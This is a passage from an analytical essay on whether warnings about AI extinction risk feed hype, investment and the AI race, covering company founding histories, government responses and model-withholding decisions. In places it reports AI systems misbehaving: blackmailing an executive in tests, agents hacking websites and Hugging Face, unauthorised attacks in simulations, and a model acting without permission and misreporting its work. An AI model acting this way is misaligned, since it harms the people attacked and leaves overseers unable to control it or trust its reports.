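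The cards left people more suspicious of a chatbot's answers but no more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot. The 1989 National Research Council committee held that risk communication should improve understanding, and by that standard the cards achieved only part of what a warning should do.

Zhou and colleagues' result cannot reassure someone who worries that warnings about extinction create hype. A patient who learns that a chatbot invents medical facts has reason to think less of it, use it less, and perhaps not invest in the company that makes it. If she is warned instead that future AI may escape human control, she hears that later systems could be far better at planning and acting than today's. That gives her no reason to think AI is incompetent, and it may make her more impressed by it.

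Warnings about error and warnings about power can both be true, since a chatbot might give bad medical advice this year and a later system might outwit its makers. But they should affect trust differently. A warning about error can lower belief in both a system's competence and its good intentions, as happened in the health experiment. After a warning about power, people may trust the system's intentions less but think it more competent. For example, the blackmail tests in Hou and colleagues' packet can make an AI model look both untrustworthy and clever, because it works out how to blackmail an executive. A single trust score would hide this pattern, because the two changes would partly cancel out.

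This distinction also affects the worry that warnings cause over-reliance. Explaining a chatbot's errors reduces how much people say they rely on it. None of these experiments measured whether a warning about extinction makes people rely more on the chatbots they already have, so that is still unknown.

### The experiment nobody has reported

None of these researchers reported whether a warning made people want to invest in AI, work on it, or have their own country build it first. The closest result is from the Observatory's December 2022 study, in which people became more worried about extinction but no more likely to support military involvement in developing AI. This is weak evidence against Karnofsky's story, because someone can want their country to build AI first without wanting the military involved, and because the Observatory had no control group and so could not tell whether the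 warnings affected that opinion.

Researchers have begun to study support for AI development. In a 2025 paper in the journal *Science Communication*, Risa Palm and two colleagues report that the way AI is presented to Americans changes how much they support its development. Hou and colleagues cite this paper as a reason to expect alarming texts to change people's views. But support for developing AI is not the same as support for racing. A person might want AI development to continue slowly under an international agreement, or want it to stop everywhere except at home.

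An experiment that tested Karnofsky's story directly would separate the two parts of the speaker's argument. Researchers could randomly assign people to four groups:

| | No argument about losing control | Argument about losing control |
|---|---|---|
| **No claim about power** | An article on an unrelated subject | Why the makers of a powerful AI might fail to control it |
| **Claim about power** | Why AI may soon surpass people at most work | Both, as in a typical warning |

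Everyone would then estimate *p*, the chance that AI becomes that powerful, and *q*, the chance of catastrophe if it does. They would also guess how well current systems perform on tasks whose results the researchers already know. Comparing those guesses with the known results would show whether the warning had made people's beliefs about today's AI less accurate, which is what critics mean by false inflation. A rise in *p* alone would not show that, since the higher estimate might be closer to the truth.

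The experiment should also measure what people do. Researchers could give each participant $10 to divide between a fund of AI companies and a fund of other companies, and let them keep the earnings. They could offer links to a machine-learning course, a course on AI safety and a campaign for regulation, and record who clicked. They could also ask whether the participant's government should try to build powerful AI first or seek an agreement to slow down, even if a rival might cheat. Repeating the questions a month later would show which effects lasted, and whether people remembered the claim about power longer than the argument about control.

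Karnofsky's worry would have strong support if people who read a full warning raised *p* but not *q*, and put more money into AI companies than people who read the unrelated article. It would also help to compare them with people who read only the claim about power, who represent what happens if advocates say nothing and the companies keep talking. A warning could make people more eager to invest than the unrelated article does, but less eager than the companies' message alone. In that case, an advocate whose audience was about to hear from the companies anyway would have a good reason to speak.

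Such an experiment could measure common reactions, but rare ones would be hard to detect. Suppose a warning doubled the share of people who went on to apply for a job building AI, from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group, more than twice as many as took part in all three of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments combined. A smaller study of machine-learning students, investors or junior officials would be more informative than a large study of the general public, because more of the participants would be in a position to act. Even then, a survey is unlikely to include the one listener in 100,000 who goes on to found an AI company.

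## Whether warnings drew founders, researchers and governments into the race

Several founders of today's leading AI companies had read or heard warnings about AI before they started, and some left records of their thinking. Those records are good evidence that the founders took the warnings seriously, but weaker evidence that the warnings changed what the founders did. They also can't show how AI would have developed without the companies.

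### DeepMind

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI and use it to solve humanity's other problems. Legg has long worried about the danger, but an enthusiast's book seems to have drawn him to the subject. He told TIME in 2023 that he had read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* more than twenty years earlier, while working as a software engineer, and had then estimated a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2028. He took this forecast seriously enough to return to university, and began a PhD in 2003. A participant in the discussion of *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?* vaguely remembered that early LessWrong posts had influenced Legg. Those posts may have shaped his later views, but LessWrong opened in 2009, six years after he started his PhD.

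People who worried about AI did help DeepMind in another way. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. That funder, the investor Peter Thiel, also gave early funding to Yudkowsky's own organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as New Statesman (2025) notes. Because this help came through a personal introduction, it may count against the community that formed around AI risk, but it is weak evidence about the effect of public warnings such as newspaper columns.

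In 2011 Legg ranked AI as the century's greatest danger and thought too few people were aware of it. But he also feared that once mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

At DeepMind, Legg often talked to job applicants about how soon AGI might arrive and how dangerous it could be, to see how they reacted. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, told TIME that her conversations with him had made her worry about her children's future, but she works there anyway. If she was already considering the job when they spoke, his warning wasn't what drew her to DeepMind, though it didn't deter her.

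### OpenAI

There is much stronger evidence that warnings influenced the founding of OpenAI. *[Linkpost] Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence* reproduces two posts that Altman published in early 2015, before OpenAI existed. He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the subject. He wanted governments to regulate its development, ideally in a way that would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He thanked Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser (who then ran Yudkowsky's institute) and "especially" Dario Amodei, among others, for reading drafts.

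*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages made public through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's response to it. On 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI".

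This resembles Karnofsky's story of the friend who hears a warning and joins the race. But the friend had not understood why haste was dangerous, while Altman had just explained the danger to his own readers. He joined because he also believed that nobody could stop the race. Evidence that governments could stop AI development might have changed his mind, but a clearer account of how AI might escape control probably would not have.

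Altman may also have tailored his message to Musk, who already feared both AI and Google. But his blog posts deserve some weight because, as one reader pointed out, he wrote them before he had money or a reputation at stake in AGI. In June 2015 he told Musk that safety should be "a first-class requirement" of the new lab. OpenAI has published his November plan for bylaws that would require board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity. He was less eager to seek outside limits straight away, and suggested waiting until the lab was under way before releasing a letter about regulation that he and Musk had been planning.

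The founders also feared that the wrong people would control AI. The Decoder concludes from the emails that Musk worried from the start about Google and DeepMind becoming too dominant. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Two months later, after Mark Zuckerberg had called his fears hysterical, Musk said he and his colleagues had created OpenAI because the world should approach AI with caution and no single company or person should control it.

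Musk did not always apply this principle to himself. His co-founders later said he had tried to make OpenAI part of Tesla, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes a 2017 email in which they objected that he could end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". The argument that AI might escape everyone's control very likely played a part in OpenAI's founding, because Altman had read and praised it a few months before he proposed the lab. Someone could still want a rival to Google without having heard that argument.

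OpenAI began competing for staff almost as soon as it was founded. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI a huge counteroffer. The next day, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. Musk later told Greg Brockman, another co-founder, to do whatever it took to hire the best people, because otherwise DeepMind would beat them.

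A few weeks after the launch, someone whose name is blacked out in the emails warned Musk that making AI freely available could increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director at the time, replied that the company should share less as it got closer to building AI, but that openness was the right policy for now, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed, and neither man suggested that the danger was a reason to slow down.

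### Anthropic

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year. By Mallaby's account, they thought OpenAI was not safe enough. Amodei had known the case for fearing AI since at least 2015, when he commented on Altman's drafts.

But the founders were already building AI. They moved from one company to another because they worried about safety, so any acceleration came mainly from adding a competitor. One participant in the *Toxoplasma* discussion listed Anthropic among the companies whose existence had made coordination harder. DeepMind's Hassabis similarly worried in June 2026 about a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

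However, Amodei publicly called for the industry to slow down in September 2026, and Altman and Musk backed him. Politicians and journalists might have paid much less attention to the same appeal from someone who did not run a leading AI company. It is too early to tell whether the appeal will slow the industry.

### Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

People who think warnings sped up AI often quote a tweet Altman posted on 3 February 2023, which the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces in full. Altman wrote that in his opinion Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and been "critical in the decision to start openai".

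Altman knew better than almost anyone why he had started OpenAI, but he also had a motive to exaggerate, since it suits the head of an AI company to say that his fiercest critic started the AI race. Smoking Robot presents his post as a retort to Yudkowsky, who two months earlier had more or less blamed Altman and his peers for humanity's coming demise.

Altman's 2015 writing only partly supports him. His blog posts praise Bostrom but do not name Yudkowsky, and neither do the 2015 emails in the collection. But one post mentions "AI-in-a-box thought experiments", which Yudkowsky made famous by playing an AI that tries to talk a person into releasing it. So Yudkowsky probably influenced Altman, at least through other people.

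Even if Yudkowsky was as important as Altman claimed, his warnings may not have been what drew people to AGI. New Statesman notes that his views have changed dramatically since he began writing in the early 2000s, when he hoped to build superintelligence himself. Some of the people he interested in AGI may have been responding to that earlier enthusiasm.

Altman's claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to speed up AI is the hardest to believe. That would put him ahead of the Google researchers who in 2017 invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the engineers who made the chips to run it. Altman could know what had motivated his colleagues, but not how AI would have developed without Yudkowsky.

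### Whether similar systems would have come anyway

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there was a 60 per cent chance OpenAI would not have existed without warnings, and that the company brought powerful AI forward by two years. The warnings would then have brought it forward by an average of 1.2 years through OpenAI. People who agree on the chance can still disagree about how much OpenAI sped up AI. In the *Toxoplasma* discussion, one participant doubted that OpenAI had been pivotal, while another tentatively thought it had sped up progress.

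A third argued that if AGI is possible, market forces will produce it "sooner or later", so the only choice was whether anyone warned people first. This leaves out the disagreement about timing, since a warning that brings a catastrophe forward by five years does harm even if the catastrophe would have happened eventually.

The job market gives some support to the view that OpenAI made little difference. In February 2016, Brockman told Musk that Google was giving Ian Goodfellow, a leading researcher, $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year, and that Facebook had verbally offered another researcher about $1.25 million a year. Large companies had commercial reasons to want these people, so most of OpenAI's early researchers would have worked on AI somewhere else without it, and the company's founding added far fewer people to the field than it employed.

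Without OpenAI, its researchers might have worked on different things. How much that matters depends on what was holding AI back. Sutskever wrote to Musk in 2016 that nobody could yet build AI because the key ideas were missing, and that finding them depended more on top people than on huge clusters of computers. If he was right, gathering talented researchers around a single goal could have saved years. But Altman had observed in 2015 that simple methods with a lot of computing power had worked better than expected. If computing power was the main constraint, falling prices would have brought the same advances within reach of Google or Facebook. Even so, somebody had to spend heavily on a simple method before anyone knew how well it would work, as OpenAI did with its GPT models.

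By 2022 OpenAI's rivals were not far behind. Willison (2026) quotes an email that Altman sent to OpenAI's board that October, two months before ChatGPT's release. He wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3, then two years old, that people could run on their own computers, "before Stability or someone else does". But that gap doesn't show how far behind rivals would have been without OpenAI, because they had seen GPT-3 and knew that the approach worked. Altman also hoped that the release would discourage competitors and make it harder for new projects to get funding, so OpenAI may have held back some rivals while encouraging others.

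Google announced its own conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not released it widely when ChatGPT came out. This suggests that the technology would have existed without OpenAI, though the public might have waited longer for it. Even without OpenAI, warnings may still have contributed to the technology, because Google's strength in AI came partly from DeepMind, which it bought in 2014. DeepMind had found its first funder with Yudkowsky's help.

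Internal documents from Google and Facebook could settle much of the question of how far OpenAI sped up the race. If it made little difference, their plans from before GPT-3 should include language models of similar size on a similar schedule. If it made a large difference, their budgets and deadlines should change sharply after its releases. Musk's lawsuit has exposed OpenAI's records but few of its rivals'. Researchers could also trace which other jobs OpenAI's early staff turned down, and how long other laboratories took to make the same discoveries without knowing OpenAI had already made them.

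The public probably got capable chatbots several months to a few years earlier because of OpenAI. That range is a judgement based on the present evidence, since nobody has measured the effect, and warnings were only partly responsible for the earlier arrival.

### How governments responded

Karnofsky feared that officials who heard about the danger would decide their own country had to build AI first. Donald Trump's response to Amodei's call for a slowdown looks like an example. On 13 September 2026, a day after the call, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026).

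However, Trump said that "negative forces" were raising fears of "things that won't happen", not that the danger was a reason to hurry. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) adds that he thought winning would help address the risks, which is closer to the reasoning Karnofsky feared. But Trump already saw AI as a contest with China. The warning failed to slow him down, and nothing in his remarks suggests that it made him want to go faster.

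Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Trump and his allies dismiss the executives' concerns as overblown or self-serving. Critics who call warnings a form of marketing make the same accusation, usually in the hope of stricter rules for the companies, but in this case it helped to justify having fewer rules.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, came closer to treating danger as a reason to race. In November 2026 he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But he was talking about an enemy using AI as a weapon, which gives a government a reason to stay ahead. The danger that AI will escape its makers' control applies to American laboratories too.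 An official who hears a warning about both dangers may remember only the one that fits his existing worries.

A few days earlier, the US government had tightened its limits on chips for China by requiring data centre operators in five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, to get a licence before giving Chinese customers access to advanced American chips. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that members of Congress, emboldened by an alleged spying scandal at Nvidia, were pressing for stricter controls. Governments have reasons to compete over AI that are unrelated to fear of extinction.

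The same two governments have also begun to talk. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that in September 2026 they agreed to create a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents, and that the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. That summer, Xi Jinping had called for laws, monitoring and early-warning systems to keep AI under human control. When he and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

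This is a real agreement on one danger, but it does little to slow development. Bessent said competition between the two countries would continue. Earlier on the day of the meeting, Trump had told other leaders he opposed any form of "globalist regulation", according to The Standard's *Trump says US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI*. He later said he and Xi favoured at least minimal guardrails. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to a Reuters report in HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*.

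It is also unclear whether warnings led to the talks. The Standard's report mentions recent incidents in which OpenAI's agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal. An official might respond to such a hack without having read Bostrom, though earlier warnings may have helped officials see it as more than an ordinary security failure.

Governments can regulate and race at once. Dowden's British government repeated the extinction warning while pursuing its "AI superpower" strategy. Counting how many governments chose each course would therefore reveal little. A better test would be whether a government's AI spending rose faster after its officials heard a warning than spending did in similar countries whose officials had heard none. No one seems to have made that comparison.

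The White House has taken up the word in Bostrom's title, *Superintelligence*. The Trump administration now prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the White House said Xi had agreed to the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump called the technology "almost completely good". The word still suggests enormous power but has lost most of its association with danger, much as Karnofsky would have expected. But AI companies also use the word, and Trump could easily have picked it up from them.

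### Early warnings and later ones

Early warnings probably did more to speed up AI than later ones. In 2015 few organisations were trying to build AGI, so a rich and well-connected reader who took the idea seriously could start another and change the field. By 2026 the large companies already existed, and the American and Chinese governments were competing for commercial and military reasons. A new warning could add much less to the race in either country, though it might still matter in a country that had not yet decided to build its own advanced AI.

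The early warnings also reached the public. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as a bestseller. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* says that Musk and Altman both read it, and that both met Bostrom at least once in 2015. Because anyone could buy the book, Bostrom could not have reached the public without also reaching the few readers who had the means to found a company.

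These histories also leave out the readers who did nothing visible. Researchers can study Altman because he founded OpenAI, but they have no list of investors who read *Superintelligence* and decided not to fund an AI company, or of students who chose another career. Other readers went to work on making AI safer. The founding of OpenAI is good evidence that early warnings helped start the race between AI companies, but it can't show whether those warnings brought dangerous AI closer on balance.

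## Whether danger sells when AI companies give the warning

Some of the founders who heard the early warnings now run companies that give their own, often about products they are preparing to sell. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in his newsletter The Batch, Google Brain co-founder Andrew Ng lists ways AI developers can gain from spreading fear. He writes that companies that train large models have pressed governments to put heavy rules on competitors, including those that publish their models openly. A few entrepreneurs have used the supposed danger of their technology to interest investors, on the theory that anything powerful enough to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Frightening talk is also an easy way to get attention, and it lets a company present its own AI as the safe one. New laws would create customers for anyone who sells help with complying.

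Ng did not think everyone who responds to these rewards is lying. He had seen people start with mild statements, receive praise or attention, and become more alarmist, partly because people feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have said. An executive could become more alarmist in this way and still be sincere. Ng named no entrepreneur and gave no figure for money raised. He cautioned that any one person's motives are hard to guess and said he preferred to argue about policies. He declared an interest as a strong supporter of open-source AI.

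Yudkowsky and Soares reply on their book's website, in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status and raise investment?* They argue that an executive's motives may be relevant to how far people should trust the executive, but not to how a superintelligent machine would behave. They add that they and others with no company to promote were giving the same warning years before the AI companies existed. They say they told Altman and Musk, before the two co-founded OpenAI, that starting it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger.

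Most people cannot assess the technical arguments about AI risk and have to rely partly on the word of those who can. A speaker's motive therefore matters to them, even though it doesn't settle whether the warning is true. To take invented figures, suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real. An academic with nothing to sell would give a warning 50 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 10 per cent of the time if it were not, so hearing her should raise the listener's estimate to about 36 per cent. An executive who profits from alarm would give the warning 80 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 60 per cent of the time if it were not, so hearing him should raise the estimate only to about 13 per cent. If he would give the warning whatever the facts, the estimate should stay at 10 per cent, because his warning would be evidence of neither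 danger nor safety.

The *FAQ* of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for an international pause in AI development, concludes that AI companies were reacting to a fear that other people had spread. Scientists and activists had warned of extinction since the early 2000s, and by PauseAI's account the companies said almost nothing about it until May 2023. Hinton left Google to speak out on the 1st of that month, OpenAI mentioned existential risk in a post on the 22nd, and company leaders signed the extinction statement on the 30th. This is a good answer to the claim that the companies invented the fear, but companies can use a fear to sell their products even if someone else started it.

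Altman's appearance before the US Senate on 16 May 2023 is harder to reconcile with the charge that such warnings are marketing. Asked about his 2015 blog post on the threat to humanity's existence, he talked about jobs and the economy, according to PauseAI. If he thought talk of extinction was good for business, he passed up a chance to use it before a large audience. But he may have chosen different messages for legislators and investors. His words alone are not enough to test the charge if critics can explain both his warnings and his silence as strategy.

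### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it is equally easy for the speaker to make whether or not it is true. The extinction statement was close to cheap talk because its signers, more than 350 by IT Brew's (2023) count, did not have to do anything afterwards. A costly signal is a statement backed by an action that would be expensive for someone who did not believe the statement.

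CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes four ways governments and AI companies can make a signal costly. They can make a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, pay a cost at the outset, commit to later costs, or make an upfront investment that they may eventually recover. A public commitment is only as credible as the penalty for breaking it is serious. PauseAI asks whether OpenAI would devote 20 per cent of its computing power to safety if it did not believe in the risk. OpenAI made that promise in July 2023 and disbanded the team responsible for the work the following May.

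The same reasoning applies to a company that says a model is too dangerous to release. Let *S* be the profit it gives up by holding the model back, *G* what it gains from looking both powerful and careful, and *D* the loss it expects to suffer if it releases a dangerous product. A company that believes its own warning will hold the model back if

*G* + *D* > *S*

For a company that does not believe the warning, *D* is zero, so it will hold the model back only if *G* is greater than *S*. Suppose *S* is $50 million, *G* is $20 million and *D* is $60 million. A company that believes the warning will hold the model back, while one that doesn't will sell it, so outsiders can learn something about a company's beliefs from what it does. If *G*, the value of the publicity, were $70 million instead, both companies would hold back and outsiders would learn nothing.

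This test shows only whether a company expects a release to hurt the company itself. A company that fears lawsuits would pass as easily as one that fears human extinction. The test also requires estimates of *S* and *G*, which companies seldom publish. Even a company that passes may be wrong about the danger. So it helps to ask in each case what the company gave up, what it gained, and whether anyone else checked the danger.

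### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, and withheld the full version because people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. It first released a version about a twelfth of the size, then larger ones, and the full model in November.

OpenAI gave up very little. It had no commercial product at the time, and the main drawback was criticism from researchers who expected it to share its work. In return it received worldwide press coverage for a model described as "too dangerous to release". Outsiders could not test the full model at first, though OpenAI gave some universities access to study it. That August, two graduates of Brown University released a copy they had trained themselves, using roughly $50,000 of computing. In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

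With *S* so small, a company that did not believe the warning could have behaved the same way. The staged release is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI was sincere. It may also have made later warnings less convincing. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) asks how easily someone could fake any given signal, and how the signal's meaning might change once people have a reason to exploit it. After GPT-2, every AI company knew that withholding a model attracts headlines.

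### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave up more in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. The general-purpose model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

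The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, since companies charge more for computing than they pay for it. They also worked rather like a free trial, because any of the partners might become a large paying customer. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* lists Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among them. It is also unclear how many other companies would have bought the model. Documents leaked in March suggested it would cost more than Anthropic's existing models, according to ShareCompare (2026). Anthropic was also courting big companies while it warned them, since Ground News' *Cybersecurity Stocks Slide Following Anthropic 'Claude Mythos' Data Leak* reports that the same leak revealed plans for an invitation-only summit for chief executives in the English countryside.

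Anthropic's warning withstood scrutiny better than its motives did. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page system card, which describes the model and its tests. More usefully, Anthropic gave early access to the model to the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had tested AI models' hacking skills since 2023. The law firm Stephenson Harwood observes that the institute's task was to measure what the model could do, not to judge why Anthropic had raised the alarm.

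The institute published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In one set of tests, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. In another test, it had to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that the institute thought would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

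Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, based on industrial equipment. The simulated networks also lacked active defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty, so the institute could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. Quinn left the question open for this reason in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* A month later, the institute tested a newer version, which took over the company network in six of ten attempts and completed the industrial simulation in three, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The newer version's success on the industrial simulation removed one reason for doubt, but the simulated networks still lacked active defenders.

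*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's claim of a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which tested exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months. The claim about finding flaws was harder to confirm. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations rose to 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing had paid for a lot of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. In curl, a heavily checked piece of free software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

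Anthropic's warning was good publicity, and it was substantially accurate about the model's ability to exploit flaws, though it probably overstated the advance in finding them. A critic who dismissed the warning because Anthropic stood to gain would have misjudged the model.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's warnings about GPT-6 Astra came with less outside evidence. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached "Critical", a level of hacking ability defined in its safety rules. The Sunday before, the company had announced that Astra had solved ten long-standing mathematical problems, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026).

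OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI reported that Astra had broken out of a hardened web browser and run commands on the underlying computer, and that it had used two previously unknown flaws during a test. OpenAI was reporting both flaws to the software's maintainers, who could confirm that they existed. Apart from that check, the company relied on its own judgment that Astra had crossed a threshold the company had written.

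The company did make some sacrifices. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. It warned other customers that safety checks might interrupt legitimate work. But Astra's abilities were only part of the reason for the delay. During a test in July, other OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave that incident as one of two reasons for strengthening its controls. A company that cared only about its reputation would also have paused some training after such an embarrassment. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after it confirmed the rating.

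Alongside its claim about danger, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, a safety claim that outsiders have since challenged. In a test that tempted models to attack surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. However, Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations of software supply chains. The two tests presented different situations, so both results may be correct. But a customer who had read only OpenAI's account would have thought Astra more obedient than the outside test suggested.

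### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, said the company had planned to launch it in October. In tests, the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

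The charge that warnings are marketing is weakest in this case. Nobody wants a model that misreports its work, whereas a buyer may want one that can break into computers, if only to test their own defences. OpenAI was also admitting that a new product was worse in important respects than the one it replaced. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says the model did worse on two safety evaluations, and that the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when a company would normally want to have something to launch.

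OpenAI still limited its losses. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company planned to find out what had gone wrong and keep improving the underlying model, which may contribute to later versions. In CSET's terms, this is a cost that the company may earn back. OpenAI also gained some credit for caution after security incidents that summer, and it avoided selling a product that might have caused another. No outsider appears to have checked the findings, but falsely admitting to such problems would be an odd way to attract customers.

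Some dangers sell much better than others. A warning that a model could be a weapon in the wrong hands implies that the model works and that responsible users should have it, so the warning can create demand among the people it frightens. Security companies had an obvious reason to want access to Mythos Preview once they heard what it might do to their customers. A warning that a model disobeys its owner gives customers a reason not to buy it. It is less clear whether a warning that AI may kill everyone helps the company that gives it. Investors may hear only that AI will be powerful, but a legislator who believes the whole message has reason to close the company down.

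### Share prices, funding and sales

Share prices offer a possible test. In an event study, economists estimate what a share would have returned on an ordinary day, subtract that from what it did return, and add up the differences over the few days around an announcement:

abnormal return = Σ (actual return − expected return)

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) applies this method to releases of AI models. Between the day a leading developer released a model and five trading days later, the shares most sensitive to AI outperformed the least sensitive by an average of 1.7 percentage points, or 0.9 after adjusting for other common influences on returns. For other developers' releases, the gap was about 1 point before adjustment. No one seems to have published a similar study of warnings.

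Such a study would be hard to do. The extinction statement came out on Tuesday 30 May 2023, just after strong demand for AI chips had sharply raised Nvidia's share price. Nvidia had also announced a new supercomputer platform and other AI products that Monday, as Fortune (2023) reported. The US stock market was closed on Monday for a public holiday, so traders first responded to both the announcements and the statement on Tuesday. If AI shares rose that day, researchers could not tell whether the statement had caused the rise.

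The leak about Mythos Preview had a clearer effect, but on other companies' shares. By mid-afternoon in London on 27 March, shares in the computer security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had fallen 5.4 and 5.5 per cent respectively, ShareCompare reported. On 7 April, when Anthropic named both companies as partners in Glasswing, CrowdStrike rose 6.2 per cent and Palo Alto Networks nearly 5 per cent, according to Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk*. CRN reported that security shares dropped after the same announcement, so the gains either did not last or did not extend to the whole industry.

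The first fall suggests that some investors took Anthropic's claims about ability seriously enough to fear a new competitor, even though analysts at the bank Berenberg expected only incremental advances. But the leaked documents both advertised a product and described a danger, and nobody can tell which part moved the shares. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares, so these prices don't show whether the warning made investors value the company more highly.

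*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) covered a longer period, using 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risks from 2016 to 2025. Shen sorted the articles into categories and tested whether investors demanded higher returns from shares that were sensitive to news in each one. Only misinformation news had a reliable effect. Shares that did well when it increased earned about half a percentage point a month more than shares that did badly when it increased. The peaks in misinformation news mostly reflected coverage of laws and policy, such as the EU's AI Act, so Shen thinks investors were responding to uncertainty about regulation.

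Shen's study can't settle whether warnings attract money. It compares returns between companies and does not test whether a warning raised the value of the AI industry as a whole. The articles also did not yield a usable measure for the category of AI system safety and failures, which would include many warnings about loss of control. The study therefore can't show whether investors reacted strongly to such warnings or ignored them.

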